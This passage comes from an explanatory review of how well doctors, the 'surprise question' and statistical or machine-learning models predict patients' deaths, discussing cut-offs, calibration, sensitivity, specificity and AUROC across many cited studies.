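| Cost if both errors count as 1 | 160 | 280 |
| Cost if a missed death counts as 3 | 400 | 340 |

Lowering the cut-off results in 90 fewer missed deaths and 210 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed death is more than 2.33 times (210/90) as bad as a false alarm. The higher cut-off is therefore better when the two errors are equally bad, and the lower one is better when a missed death is three times as bad.

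The same calculation applies to the PiPS2 estimates in weeks. If missed deaths and false alarms count equally, predicting death within a week only for patients given a week or less produces the fewest errors. If a missed death counts as three errors, that policy has a weighted total of 499. Including everyone given two weeks lowers the total to 417, and also including those given three weeks raises it to 424. Predicting death sparingly, as the doctors did, was therefore sensible for keeping total errors low, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whose family to call if being too late is much worse than being too early.

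Missed deaths and false alarms can both do harm. White, Reid and colleagues (2019), in *Imminent death*, note that recognising that a patient is dying allows staff to stop harmful treatment, respect the patient's last wishes and bring the family together. They also describe complaints about the Liverpool Care Pathway, a British protocol for the last days of life, which staff had used for some patients who were not about to die. The harm from an error depends on how people act on the prediction. For example, a false alarm that prompts a conversation about a patient's wishes does less harm than one that leads doctors to stop treatment.

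Correct predictions can involve harm too. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) replaces the harm of a missed case with the benefit of catching it, which is the harm of missing the case minus the harm that remains when doctors find it. In the paper's ovarian cancer example, a missed cancer has a harm of 95, a detected one 15, and a false alarm 5. The benefit is 80, and the cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. If warning that a patient is dying would not change what anyone does, the benefit is small and the cut-off should be high.

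Wynants and colleagues conclude that a model has no single sensitivity, because its sensitivity changes with the cut-off. The same is true of a doctor who thinks in probabilities.

White and colleagues' own study shows this with 99 palliative care doctors, who read summaries of 20 real patients and estimated each patient's chance of dying within 72 hours. Half of the patients had died in that time.

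| Stated chance of death counted as a prediction of death | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 79% | 52% |
| 70% or more | 69% | 64% |
| 80% or more | 58% | 75% |
| 90% or more | 44% | 85% |

With a cutoff of 50%, these doctors raised many false alarms and missed relatively few deaths, the reverse of the pattern in PiPS2. With a cutoff of 90%, they missed more than half of the deaths but raised far fewer false alarms. The paper treated forecasts between two limits as indeterminate and left them out. The remaining forecasts were more accurate, but excluding those from 11% to 89%, for example, removed 62% of all forecasts.

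The doctors in this study predicted death too readily. They put the risk of death above 50% in 64% of their forecasts, and when they put it at 90% or higher, only 75% of the patients died. However, twenty summaries are a small sample, the doctors could not examine the patients, and the share of deaths was higher than in ordinary practice.

### Why calibration still matters

The rule for choosing a cut-off works only if the stated risks are accurate. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a calibrated forecaster can adjust the cut-off when the relative harm of missed deaths and false alarms changes, or when deaths become more common. The optimist who halves every risk cannot safely do this. If missed deaths were three times as bad as false alarms, the optimist would correctly choose a cut-off of 25% but would still name only the 100 sickest patients, and the weighted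 total of errors would be 400 instead of 340. Halving the cut-off to 12.5% would correct the mistake, but only someone who knew about the bias could do that.

Counting correct answers would hide the problem, because the optimist is right about 840 of the 1,000 patients, while an accurate doctor using the same 25% cut-off is right about only 720. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* reports a similar result for a real model that underestimated the risk of ovarian cancer. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, the share of women it classified correctly at a 10% cut-off fell. The correction improved the probabilities, but accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer, even though the reason for choosing a 10% cut-off is that a missed cancer is worse.

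### Telling optimism, caution and weak discrimination apart

Three doctors could name the same 100 of the 1,000 invented patients for different reasons. Suppose a missed death is three times as bad as a false alarm, so all three doctors should use a cut-off of 25%.

| Doctor | Risks stated for the three groups | Cut-off used | Deaths expected (180 occur) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 30%, 15%, 2.5% | 25% | 90 | 0.79 |
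| Cautious | 60%, 30%, 5% | 50% | 180 | 0.79 |
| Poorly informed | 60%, 13%, 13% | 25% | 180 | 0.64 |

The optimistic doctor underestimates the risks. The cautious doctor knows the risks but wants more certainty before predicting death than the consequences of a wrong prediction justify. The poorly informed doctor can recognise the sickest patients but cannot tell the other 900 apart, so gives each of them the average risk for that group. All three doctors have a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 95%, and no number of further yes/no answers about such patients would distinguish the doctors.

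Asking doctors for each patient's risk of death as a percentage would help researchers distinguish optimism, poor information and caution. Comparing the percentages with outcomes at each level of risk would show whether a doctor is optimistic, and a low AUROC would suggest that the doctor is poorly informed. To identify caution, researchers would also need the same doctor's yes/no prediction for each patient, which would show how high the risk must be before the doctor predicts death. Whether that cut-off is too high depends on how harmful missed deaths and false alarms are, which researchers would have to establish separately.

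The remedy depends on why the doctor misses deaths. Feedback about past forecasts could help the optimist, while the cautious doctor needs to agree on a lower cut-off. The poorly informed doctor needs better information about the patients, and lowering the cut-off would only add false alarms among people whose risks look identical.

In PiPS2, the doctors' probabilities were close to calibrated and they ranked patients well, so neither optimism nor especially poor ranking explains why they missed 63% of the deaths within a week. The most likely explanation is that they predicted a week or less only for patients who were more likely than not to die in that time, while most of the deaths were among patients who had been more likely to survive the week. Comparing each doctor's percentages with the same doctor's estimates in weeks would test this directly, but Stone and colleagues did not publish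 the two together. The doctors also gave the percentages last and may have adjusted them to fit their earlier answers.

Optimism probably contributed more in the Chicago hospice study, where the doctors' probability estimates were also too optimistic. But doctors can miss many deaths without being optimistic overall. The South Korean oncologists missed almost half of the deaths within 12 weeks, even though they underestimated survival on the whole. The surprise question allows only a yes or no answer, so we can't tell from its sensitivity and specificity which of these explanations is right.

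## What happens when doctors are asked whether a death would surprise them?

The American physician Joanne Lynn, who also worked on the SUPPORT study, devised the surprise question to find people who might benefit from palliative care. As White, Kupeli and colleagues (2017) recount in *How accurate is the ‘Surprise Question’ at identifying patients*, she asked whether a person was "sick enough that it would be no surprise" if they died within six months or a year. American hospices asked a stricter question, whether death within six months was likely. Lynn wanted to include people who might live for years but were so fragile that a small setback could kill them. A letter in a geriatrics journal, *Response to “The Surprise Question in Older Hospitalized Patients”* (2022), describes them as "in a precarious balance with their physiology".

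The question now usually covers the next 12 months. In Britain, the Gold Standards Framework, a programme for identifying people near the end of life, encourages clinicians to ask themselves this question. An answer of "no, I would not be surprised" can lead to a referral to palliative care.

### Does the wording lower the cut-off?

Doctors may not be surprised by a death they considered unlikely. A doctor who gives a patient a 25% chance of dying within a year would predict survival, but might not be surprised if the patient died. Doctors should therefore need a lower probability of death to say they would not be surprised than to predict that the patient will die.

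Two Dutch studies show this effect. Ermers studied cancer outpatients, and Veldhoven studied older people in general practice. Both groups are among the 56 groups of patients reviewed by Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024) in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*. Doctors who said that a patient's death within a year would not surprise them also had to say whether they would be surprised if the patient was still alive after a year. Doctors who would be surprised by survival think that death is likely, not just possible.

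| Doctor's answer | Cancer outpatients (118 of 379 died) | Older people in general practice (26 of 292 died) |
|---|---|---|
| Death would not be a surprise | 188 patients; sensitivity 87%, specificity 67% | 161 patients; sensitivity 92%, specificity 48% |
| Survival would also be a surprise | 83 patients; sensitivity 52%, specificity 92% | 22 patients; sensitivity 38%, specificity 95% |

Palliative care doctors in Japan also seem to have used a low cut-off. Hamano's study, in the same review, covered 2,361 patients with advanced cancer, about 14% of whom died within a week. For 39% of the patients, the doctors said a death that week would not surprise them, which gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 68%. In PiPS2, where the same share of patients died within a week, the doctors' estimates in weeks had a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 98%. The doctors and health systems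 differed, but the wording of the question probably explains much of the gap.

General practitioners (GPs) seem to need a higher risk of death before they answer "no". For *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care* (White, Oostendorp and colleagues, 2021), 250 GPs read descriptions of invented patients, estimated each patient's chance of dying within 12 months and answered the surprise question. On average, they consistently answered "no" only when they put the risk above 49.8%, almost exactly the 50% at which a yes/no prediction should switch. This threshold varied widely (standard deviation 22.7 percentage points) and was higher among older GPs. More than half of the GPs were also inconsistent, saying that one patient's death would surprise them but that the death of another patient, to whom they had given a lower risk, would not.

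### What the pooled figures conceal

Three reviews have pooled the surprise question's sensitivity and specificity. Downar led the earliest and defended it in *The authors respond to “The utility and value of the ‘surprise question’”* (2017). The largest is *The utility of the surprise question* (van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues, 2022).

| Review | Size | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
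| Downar's 2017 review | 16 studies, 11,621 patients | 67.0% | 80.2% |
| van Lummel and colleagues | 59 studies, 88,268 assessments | 71.4% | 74.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 56 cohorts, 68,829 patients | 69% | 69% |

The reviews share many studies, so their results are not independent. Among patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors, only 37% died in the first review and 40% in the third. If doctors had judged the risks accurately and answered "no" only when the risk of death was above 50%, more than half of these patients should have died. On average, then, doctors either used a lower cut-off or overestimated the risk.

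Few of the individual studies had results close to the averages. Gupta and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the variation in sensitivity between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. The next table takes five studies from their review and adds the share of patients whom clinicians flagged by answering "no, I would not be surprised".

| Patients and period | Died | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
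|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted with chronic lung disease, 30 days | 4% | 5% | 12.5% | 95.3% |
| High-risk primary care, Boston, one year | 6% | 7% | 20.5% | 94.4% |
| Emergency admissions aged 65 or over, one month | 10% | 20% | 43.3% | 82.0% |
| Cancer outpatients, Netherlands, one year | 31% | 50% | 87.3% | 67.4% |
| Palliative care, Japan, 30 days | 47% | 78% | 95.6% | 37.0% |

When clinicians flag a larger share of patients, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Averaging the Boston and Japanese results would give a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 66%, which match neither place's results. The lung disease figure is very uncertain because only 16 patients died within 30 days, two of whom clinicians had flagged. Asked about one year instead, clinicians in the same study flagged 38 of the 81 patients who died (47%), with a specificity of 75%.

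Clinicians also flag more patients in groups where more die. In studies where fewer than 14% of patients died, Gupta and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 74%. Where more than 23% died, sensitivity was 83% and specificity was 56%. This could happen even if doctors kept the same cut-off, because more patients in a sicker group are above it.

The emergency admissions in the table come from *Association of Emergency Clinicians' Assessment of Mortality Risk With Actual 1-Month Mortality* (Ouchi, Strout and colleagues, 2019), which mislabels its positive predictive value (20%) as sensitivity and its negative predictive value (93%) as specificity. The paper's counts show that clinicians had flagged 685 of 1,581 deaths, a sensitivity of 43%. These are counts of hospital visits, so a patient admitted twice in the month before death counts twice. When each patient counts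 once, clinicians had flagged 533 of the 893 who died, or 60%.

The two older reviews and the newest one also disagree about individual studies. For a study of heart failure patients in general practice, White and colleagues give a sensitivity of 11.6%, the lowest in their 2017 review, while Gupta and colleagues give 78.6%. Both use the same four counts, but in White's version 95 patients died and GPs flagged 14 patients in all, while in Gupta's 14 died and GPs flagged 95. Gupta's version is more plausible, because it would be unusual for 41% of such patients to die within a year. However, Gupta and colleagues seem to have reversed the answers in an American study of kidney patients. In their table, 26% of the patients whose deaths would have been surprising died within a year, compared with 8% of the others. *About the “surprise question”* (Costantini and Higginson, 2017), a letter about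 Downar's review, describes another study that had swapped sensitivity and specificity.

### One year or two?

The Boston doctors in the table flagged only 114 of 1,737 patients, including 23 of the 112 who died. After that 2016 study, Lakin's team suspected that asking about a longer period would work better. Lakin, Robinson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Prioritizing Primary Care Patients for a Communication Intervention Using the “Surprise Question”* by asking primary care doctors about the next two years. The doctors flagged 452 of 1,163 patients, including 143 of the 180 who died, for a sensitivity of 79.4% and a specificity of 68.6%.

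The extra year in which patients could die does not explain the higher sensitivity. When Lakin and colleagues compared the same answers with deaths in the first year only, sensitivity was still 84.6%, and specificity was 65.0%. About 8% of patients died in that year, compared with 6% in the earlier study. The biggest change was that doctors flagged 39% of patients instead of 7%. Asking about two years apparently made them more willing to say that a death would not be a surprise. However, the two studies covered different patients, and Lakin and colleagues caution that the screening and training in their programme may have affected the results.

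Nurses who answered the two-year question flagged a smaller share of patients, 24% of 1,448, with a sensitivity of 52.6% and a specificity of 80.6%. About 32% of the patients flagged by either profession died within two years.

Both a doctor and a nurse answered the question for 1,034 patients. When a "no" from either counted as a prediction of death, sensitivity was 82.6% and specificity 62.7%. When both had to answer "no", sensitivity fell to 50.3% and specificity rose to 86.7%. A clinic could therefore adjust its cut-off by choosing between these rules, without asking anyone for a percentage.

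### Does the disease matter, or the doctor?

*The 'Surprise' Question in Haemato-Oncology* (Gerlach, Weber and Schmidtmann, 2025) covers 672 outpatients at a German university clinic. In late 2012, their doctors answered the one-year question for each patient on the day's appointment list. Within a year, 53 of the 512 patients with blood cancers died, and the doctors had not flagged 41 of them (77%). Of the 160 patients with solid tumours, 52 died, and the doctors had not flagged 22 of them (42%).

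Blood cancers are hard to forecast. Some patients with acute leukaemia are close to death when the disease begins but recover, and nobody can be sure how a relapse will respond to treatment. The doctors flagged 31 patients with blood cancers, fewer than the number who died.

The type of cancer had no clear effect on whether doctors answered correctly once Gerlach and colleagues accounted for other factors, including which doctor had answered and whether and when the patient died. Deaths were harder to foresee the further away they were. Each extra day before death lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 0.9%, or about 24% over a month.

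Accuracy also varied between doctors. One doctor was right about 74 of 79 patients (94%). After adjustment, the other doctors' odds of being right ranged from about an eighth to about half of that doctor's. These estimates are imprecise. A doctor who never flagged anyone would have been right about 90% of the patients with blood cancers.

The same doctors also seemed to use "not surprised" for very different forecasts. When they flagged a patient, they noted whether survival might be less than three months. Patients with that note lived a median of 113 days, while the other flagged patients lived a median of 459 days, well beyond the question's one-year limit.

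Doctors flag patients much more readily when the cancer is known to be incurable. In *Comparison of different proxy approaches to determine the need*, Reichel, Heckel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers about 316 patients with incurable cancer admitted to a German university hospital in 2017. Doctors flagged 71% of them, and the published percentages imply that about 65% died within a year. Doctors had flagged 85.7% of the patients who died (sensitivity) and had not flagged 55.5% of those who survived (specificity).

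Reichel and colleagues also compared these one-year answers with deaths in the first 30 days. Sensitivity rose to 90.7%, because the patients who died that soon were among the easiest to recognise. Specificity fell to 36.1%, because flagged patients who died later in the year now counted as false alarms. Asking the Japanese doctors about a shorter period had the opposite effect. They flagged half as many patients when asked about seven days as when asked about 30, so their sensitivity was lower and their specificity higher for the seven-day question.

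Comparisons between diseases depend heavily on which studies reviewers include. Gerlach and colleagues report that Van Lummel and colleagues found a sensitivity of 82.5% for lung diseases other than cancer, while Gupta and colleagues found 56% for respiratory patients. In *Clinical Frailty Scale, Surprise Question and 1-year Mortality in Older Patients*, a study of 583 people with advanced kidney disease, clinicians flagged only 19 of the 52 who died within a year. Their answers also added little to a separate rating of frailty. Among patients not rated as frail, 10% of those flagged died, compared with 6% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

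Neither profession always does better. In White and colleagues' 2017 review, doctors had a slightly higher AUROC than nurses (0.735 compared with 0.688), but van Lummel and colleagues found no notable difference. In Straw's British study of heart failure, which is included in Gupta and colleagues' review, specialist heart failure nurses foresaw 90% of deaths with a specificity of 44%, while ward nurses foresaw 66% with a specificity of 73%. The difference between these two groups of nurses was as large as the one between the Boston doctors and nurses, and mostly reflects how readily each group flagged patients.

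Gupta and colleagues conclude that the question works best with experienced clinicians, but experience may also lower the cut-off for flagging a patient. In *Observational study of agreement between attending and trainee physicians*, Yarnell, Jewell and colleagues (2021) asked senior doctors and trainees the question about the same 417 hospital patients. The senior doctors flagged 298 patients and foresaw 89% of the deaths, with a specificity of 40%. The trainees flagged 250 and foresaw 83%, with a specificity of 54%. The senior doctors missed 11 fewer deaths but raised 37 more false alarms.

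### Why are patients who are not flagged so likely to live?

In most studies, around nine in ten of the patients whom clinicians did not flag survived. This proportion, called the negative predictive value, tends to be high when few patients die, even if doctors miss most of the deaths. In the first Boston study, doctors missed 89 of the 112 deaths, but 94.5% of the patients they did not flag survived the year. That was less than one percentage point above the 93.6% survival rate among all patients in the study.

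Van Lummel and colleagues calculated how their pooled sensitivity and specificity would work in groups with different death rates.

| Share of patients who die | Flagged patients who die | Unflagged patients who survive | Survivors if nobody is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 98.0% | 95% |
| 25% | 47.8% | 88.6% | 75% |

The negative predictive value is higher in the first row, but the question is more informative in the second. There, unflagged patients were almost 14 percentage points more likely to survive than patients overall, compared with three points in the healthier group. Reichel and colleagues' hospital patients are a more extreme case. Only 67.8% of those whom doctors did not flag survived the year, but that was almost twice the survival rate of about 35% among all the patients.

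The share of correct answers has the same weakness. Across 22 studies in White and colleagues' 2017 review, 82% of clinicians' 25,718 answers were right, but 84% would have been right if clinicians had said every patient's death would surprise them.

### Is death the right test?

For Lynn's purpose, flagging a patient who survives the year is not necessarily a mistake. *Response to “The Surprise Question in Older Hospitalized Patients”* rejects death within a year as a test of the question's validity. In *Response to the Letter to the Editor* (2022), the criticized researchers agreed with Lynn's aim but still considered deaths worth counting, because people in the last phase of life particularly need to plan their care.

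Downar similarly replied that the 2017 review had examined how people use the question, not how its inventor meant them to use it. Downar also pointed out that predicting death poorly doesn't show that the question is good at finding people who need palliative care, and the review had found no studies that tested this. Costantini and Higginson would base referrals on patients' needs instead, because severe symptoms can begin long before death.

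Reichel and colleagues counted patients as needing specialist palliative care if they had a severe symptom or concern, were already in contact with a palliative care team, or died within a year. By this definition, 91.6% of the patients whom doctors flagged needed it. However, staff had rated symptoms only for flagged patients, so the study could not detect severe symptoms in the others.

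## Do models trained on medical records predict death better than doctors?

A statistical model gives every patient a score, so researchers can set the cut-off where the model misses as many deaths as doctors do. Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022) did this at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, in *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, and found that the model raised about a third as many false alarms as the doctors.

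### How a model learns from past patients

Researchers train a model on patients whose outcomes they already know. For each patient, they pick a date, collect the medical record up to then, and note whether the patient died within the forecast period. An algorithm looks for combinations of facts that separate the patients who died from those who lived, and turns them into a formula. The formula gives each new patient a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose a cut-off for predicting death.

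The City of Hope team used records of 28,484 patients from 2013 to 2019, with 493 items per patient, including age, diagnoses and changes in laboratory results over the previous 180 days. Their model consisted of 357 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a patient, such as whether a blood result is below a certain level, and each path through the questions ends in a number that raises or lowers the patient's score. The training algorithm adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the errors made by the earlier ones.

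The choice of past patients can bias a model's predictions. Records from the last days of life may reveal that a patient is dying, so the team made no training predictions within seven days of a death. Patients with no recorded death may have died elsewhere, so the team counted them as living only if they had visited at least a year after the prediction date. That rule leaves out living patients who moved away but keeps patients who died, which could make the scores too high when read as percentages. This did not affect the comparison with clinicians, which used only the order of the scores.

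### The same share of deaths missed, with fewer false alarms

From December 2019, City of Hope's clinicians had to answer a three-month surprise question whenever they ordered a new drug regimen for a patient with a solid tumour that had spread. The model was already running, hidden from clinicians. Zachariah and colleagues paired 3,099 answers about 2,041 patients with the model's most recent score from the previous 30 days. The answers came from 57 doctors and 17 advanced practice clinicians, such as nurse practitioners.

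The percentages below are published figures, and the approximate counts are calculated from them. The number of deaths differs slightly between the two columns, probably because the model's three-month period began a few days earlier.

| | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within three months | 471 | 446 |
| Deaths foreseen | 140 | 132 |
| Sensitivity | 29.7% | 29.5% |
| False alarms | 263 | 88 |
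| Specificity | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.7% | 89.1% |

The model missed seven deaths in ten because the researchers had set its cut-off to match the clinicians. They could instead have matched the number of false alarms and counted how many more deaths the model predicted. The paper does not report that figure, but we can estimate it by assuming that the scores of patients who died and patients who survived form two bell curves of equal width. With the model's AUROC of 0.812, these curves imply a sensitivity of 28% at a specificity of 96.7%, close to the actual 29.5%. At the clinicians' specificity of 90%, they imply a sensitivity of about 49%, so the model would probably have predicted about half of the deaths with the same number of false alarms as the clinicians.

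The setting may have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. They answered the question just after deciding to start a new treatment, so patients they considered too close to death for more treatment would mostly have been absent. The results therefore largely leave out the clinicians' ability to recognize those patients.

On the other hand, late reports of deaths may have made the model look slightly worse than it was. Reports of deaths outside the hospital could take up to six months to arrive, and the gap between the model and the clinicians slowly widened as the records were updated.

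### Why the two AUROCs are not comparable

Zachariah and colleagues also report an AUROC of 81.2% for the model and 59.8% for the clinicians. Most of this 21-point difference comes from comparing the model's score with the clinicians' yes/no answers.

A yes/no answer gives the ROC curve only one point between the two corners of the graph, where a forecaster flags nobody or everybody. Let s be the sensitivity at that point and f the false-alarm rate. Straight lines from the point to the corners leave a triangle of area fs/2 below the first line and a four-sided shape of area (1 − f)(s + 1)/2 below the second. Together they make

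area = (s + 1 − f)/2 = (sensitivity + specificity)/2.

The clinicians' area is (29.7 + 90.0)/2, or 59.85%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. If the researchers kept only the model's yes/no predictions at the matched cut-off, its area would be reduced in the same way, to (29.5 + 96.7)/2, or 63.1%.

The three-point gap, however, understates the model's advantage, because the formula gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight even though there were almost six survivors for every death. The model's specificity was 6.7 points higher, which meant false alarms for about 175 fewer patients.

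A fairer comparison would need percentages from the clinicians. If their judgements also followed two bell curves of equal width, their sensitivity and specificity would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70. The model's AUROC of 0.81 would still be clearly better, but by about half the published margin.

### Where the model's advantage came from

Zachariah and colleagues repeated the comparison for each type of cancer, again matching the model's sensitivity to the clinicians'. The share of patients flagged is calculated from the published percentages.

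| Cancer | Pairs | Clinicians flagged | Clinicians' sensitivity | Clinicians' positive predictive value | Model's positive predictive value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 697 | 11% | 37.5% | 36.5% | 53.2% | 1.7 to 32.5 |
| Gastrointestinal | 937 | 25% | 52.1% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 4.1 to 18.5 |
| Genitourinary and gynaecological | 376 | 7% | 20.0% | 32.1% | 42.1% | −15.7 to 35.6 |
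| Lung | 639 | 5% | 9.6% | 46.7% | 63.6% | −10.6 to 43.4 |
| Rare | 450 | 9% | 23.1% | 38.5% | 60.9% | −1.3 to 45.3 |

The model's predictions of death were right more often than clinicians' predictions in every group, but chance could explain the difference in three of them. Clinicians flagged only about 30 patients with lung cancer, too few for a firm result.

The difference is 25 points for all patients together but only 10 to 22 points within each group, because the clinicians used very different cut-offs. Those treating gastrointestinal cancers flagged a quarter of their patients, while those treating lung cancer flagged one in 20, even though lung cancer patients were more likely to die. The model used one cut-off for everybody in the overall comparison, but in the separate comparisons its cut-off had to match that of each group's clinicians.

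The separate comparisons add up to about 132 correct predictions of death out of 273, or 48%, compared with 35% for the clinicians and 60% for the model with a single cut-off. So a little over half of the model's advantage over the clinicians came from ranking patients better within each type of cancer, and the rest came from using the same cut-off for every type. Clinicians could achieve some of the latter improvement without a model if they agreed on how likely a death must be before they answer "no, I would not be surprised".

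Clinicians answered the question more than once for 708 patients whose treatment changed. They changed their answer for only 31 of these patients, although the correct answer changed for 155. The model updated its score when new laboratory results arrived, and its advantage was larger for these patients (28 points) than for those with a single answer (16 points).

Much of the model's advantage came from patients who were very close to death. When the researchers left out predictions made within about 36 days of a death, the model and the clinicians had similar positive predictive values. The model's correct predictions came a median of 28.5 days before death, compared with 37.5 days for the clinicians'. A warning four weeks before death can still help a family, but it may be too late to spare the patient a course of chemotherapy.

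### When doctors give a length of time or a percentage

Other studies asked doctors for forecasts that researchers could rank. In *Automated model versus treating physician for predicting survival time*, Gensheimer, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) enrolled 899 patients having radiotherapy at Stanford for cancer that had spread. Radiation oncologists estimated how long each patient would live. A model trained on 14,600 patients made forecasts from doctors' notes, laboratory results and vital signs, and a traditional model used only how well patients could manage everyday activities.

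The analysis covered 685 of the patients, who lived a median of 11.7 months. For survival to one year, the AUROC was 0.77 for the machine-learning model, 0.72 for the doctors and 0.68 for the traditional model. The doctors' figure is imprecise: its 95% interval (0.63 to 0.81) contains the machine-learning model's entire interval (0.73 to 0.81).

*Machine Learning Boosts Cancer Prognosis* (2021), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports a second measure, the C-index, which is the chance that, of two random patients, the one who lived longer also had the longer forecast. It was 0.70 for the model, 0.67 for the doctors and 0.64 for the traditional model, and a combination of the doctors' and the model's forecasts scored highest. Gensheimer later described an early version of the model as having "approximately doctor-level performance", which is fair because the differences are so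 small.

The gap was larger at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. For *Comparing Clinician Estimates versus a Statistical Tool for Predicting Risk of Death*, researchers emailed clinicians the day after a cancer patient was admitted and asked them to estimate the patient's chance of dying within 45 days. The model used laboratory results, age, sex, body measurements and recent admissions, but not cancer stage. Of 911 patients, 229 died within 45 days. The AUROC was 0.834 for the model and 0.753 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.081 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.125).

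These clinicians consistently overestimated the risk of death, as the intensive care staff in Austria, France and Switzerland had, while the model's percentages were accurate. Acting on the clinicians' estimates would have done more harm than good for any decision that required a risk of at least 50%. At that cut-off, a false alarm does as much harm as a correct prediction does good, which means that fewer than half of the patients whom clinicians placed above 50% died.

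The clinicians' pessimism does not explain their lower AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked. But differences between clinicians could explain some of it. A hospital-wide AUROC compares patients rated by different clinicians, so a patient given 40% may rank above one given 30% only because someone else filled in the survey. This could not happen with the model, which used the same scale for every patient.

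Clinicians who had known the patient for at least a week also predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.804 compared with 0.728 for the others. Clinicians answered only 31% of the emails, so those who took part may not have been typical. Combining the clinicians' estimates with the model's raised the AUROC to 0.853, apparently because the clinicians had noticed things that the model's data did not contain.

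### Short scores in palliative care

Models do less well against palliative care specialists. The PiPS-B formula was only as accurate as the agreed forecasts of a doctor and nurse, but *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* shows that the formula and the clinicians were often right about different patients.

| | Clinicians right | Clinicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PiPS-B right | 685 | 225 |
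| PiPS-B wrong | 229 | 345 |

The clinicians and the formula were each right about 61% of the patients, and at least one of them was right about 77%. Nobody can always know which to believe, but the table shows that the formula was right about some patients the clinicians got wrong, so it can still be useful even though it was no more accurate overall.

In the study that developed PiPS-B, the formula was more accurate than a doctor or nurse alone, but not clearly better than the forecast the two agreed on. *A systematically structured review of biomarkers of dying in cancer patients* describes a Korean test of PiPS-A and PiPS-B on 202 hospital patients. PiPS-A was right for 52.0% of them, PiPS-B for 49.5% and doctors for 46.5%. The doctors made their forecasts alone, and PiPS-A was right for only 11 more patients than they were.

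Stone and colleagues tested four older tools on the PiPS2 patients and found none better than the clinicians. One of them, the Palliative Prognostic Index, uses symptoms and physical condition to predict whether a patient will live less than three weeks, three to six weeks, or longer. It was right for 54.2% of the patients, while the clinicians were right for 62.5%.

The Palliative Prognostic Score, which sorts patients into three bands by their chance of surviving 30 days, came closer, with an AUROC of 0.771. The clinicians' own percentages, sorted into the same bands, give an AUROC of 0.759 when calculated from the published counts. However, the score is not independent of clinicians' judgment, because one of its six components is the clinician's prediction of survival.

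Two earlier studies cited by Stone and colleagues did find the Palliative Prognostic Score better than doctors. In one, its C-index was 0.64 and the doctors' was 0.56. Both studies used the full score, from 0 to 17.5, which retains more information than the three bands. Stone and colleagues object that clinicians using the tool would see only the band.

### A better score, or a different cut-off?

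Sharma, Masarwa and colleagues (2026), in *Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression*, studied patients at a Nottingham hospital whose cancer was pressing on the spinal cord. Oncologists estimated survival when they referred the patients. Surgeons later calculated the Tokuhashi score, a points system based on the patient's condition and the spread of the cancer. The published results for 99 patients seem to show that the score was far better than the oncologists' estimates at identifying those who would die within six months.

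| Prediction | Died within 6 months: oncologists | Died within 6 months: Tokuhashi | Lived longer: oncologists | Lived longer: Tokuhashi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 17 | 39 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 to 12 months | 25 | 15 | 13 | 17 |
| Over 12 months | 13 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| All patients | 55 | 55 | 44 | 44 |

The score predicted 39 of the 55 deaths, a sensitivity of 71%, while the oncologists predicted 17, or 31%. But the score also produced 20 false alarms, compared with the oncologists' four.

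If we also counted the oncologists' forecasts of six to 12 months as predictions of early death, they would have foreseen 42 deaths with 17 false alarms, which is better than the score on both counts. Although the oncologists were too optimistic, they ranked the patients at least as well as the score did, with an AUROC over all three categories of about 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the score.

With so few patients, the difference in ranking could be due to chance. The oncologists also had more information, including how each cancer had responded to treatment, while the surgeons worked from a one-page summary. (Sharma and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the same summaries, and language models raise separate questions.)

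### When the model misses the deaths

A model can predict death less often than doctors do. Epic's medical record software, used by many American hospitals, includes a formula called the End of Life Care Index. The index gives adults a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of dying within a year, and labels those who score 45 or more as high-risk.

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) compared the index with two oncologists' answers to the one-year surprise question at Stanford. In 105 of 150 cases of hospital inpatients with cancer, the oncologists would not have been surprised if the patient died within a year. The index labelled only 28 of those 105 as high-risk. Measured against the oncologists' answers, its sensitivity was 27% and its specificity was 91%.

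Those figures measure agreement with two oncologists, who were co-authors of the paper. Lu and colleagues did not follow the patients to see who died, so the results cannot show whether the index was too low or the oncologists were too pessimistic. They counted each "not surprised" as a death and calculated that the index predicted only a third as many deaths as it should have. But doctors often give that answer when they think death is possible rather than likely. The software company also says that the scores are not meant to be calibrated percentages.

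A hospital model that Lu and colleagues tested on similar patients agreed with the oncologists much more often, with a sensitivity of 89%. However, the oncologists could see that model's warnings in the records, and one sometimes looked at them before answering about patients with rarer cancers. Some of the agreement may have come from that oncologist copying the model.

*Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, 2025) then tested the Epic index at the same cut-off, but on different patients and against actual deaths instead of doctors' opinions. Of 1,283 Stanford outpatients whose cancer had spread, 297 died within a year. The index had labelled 484 patients as high-risk, including 186 of those who died, for a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70%.

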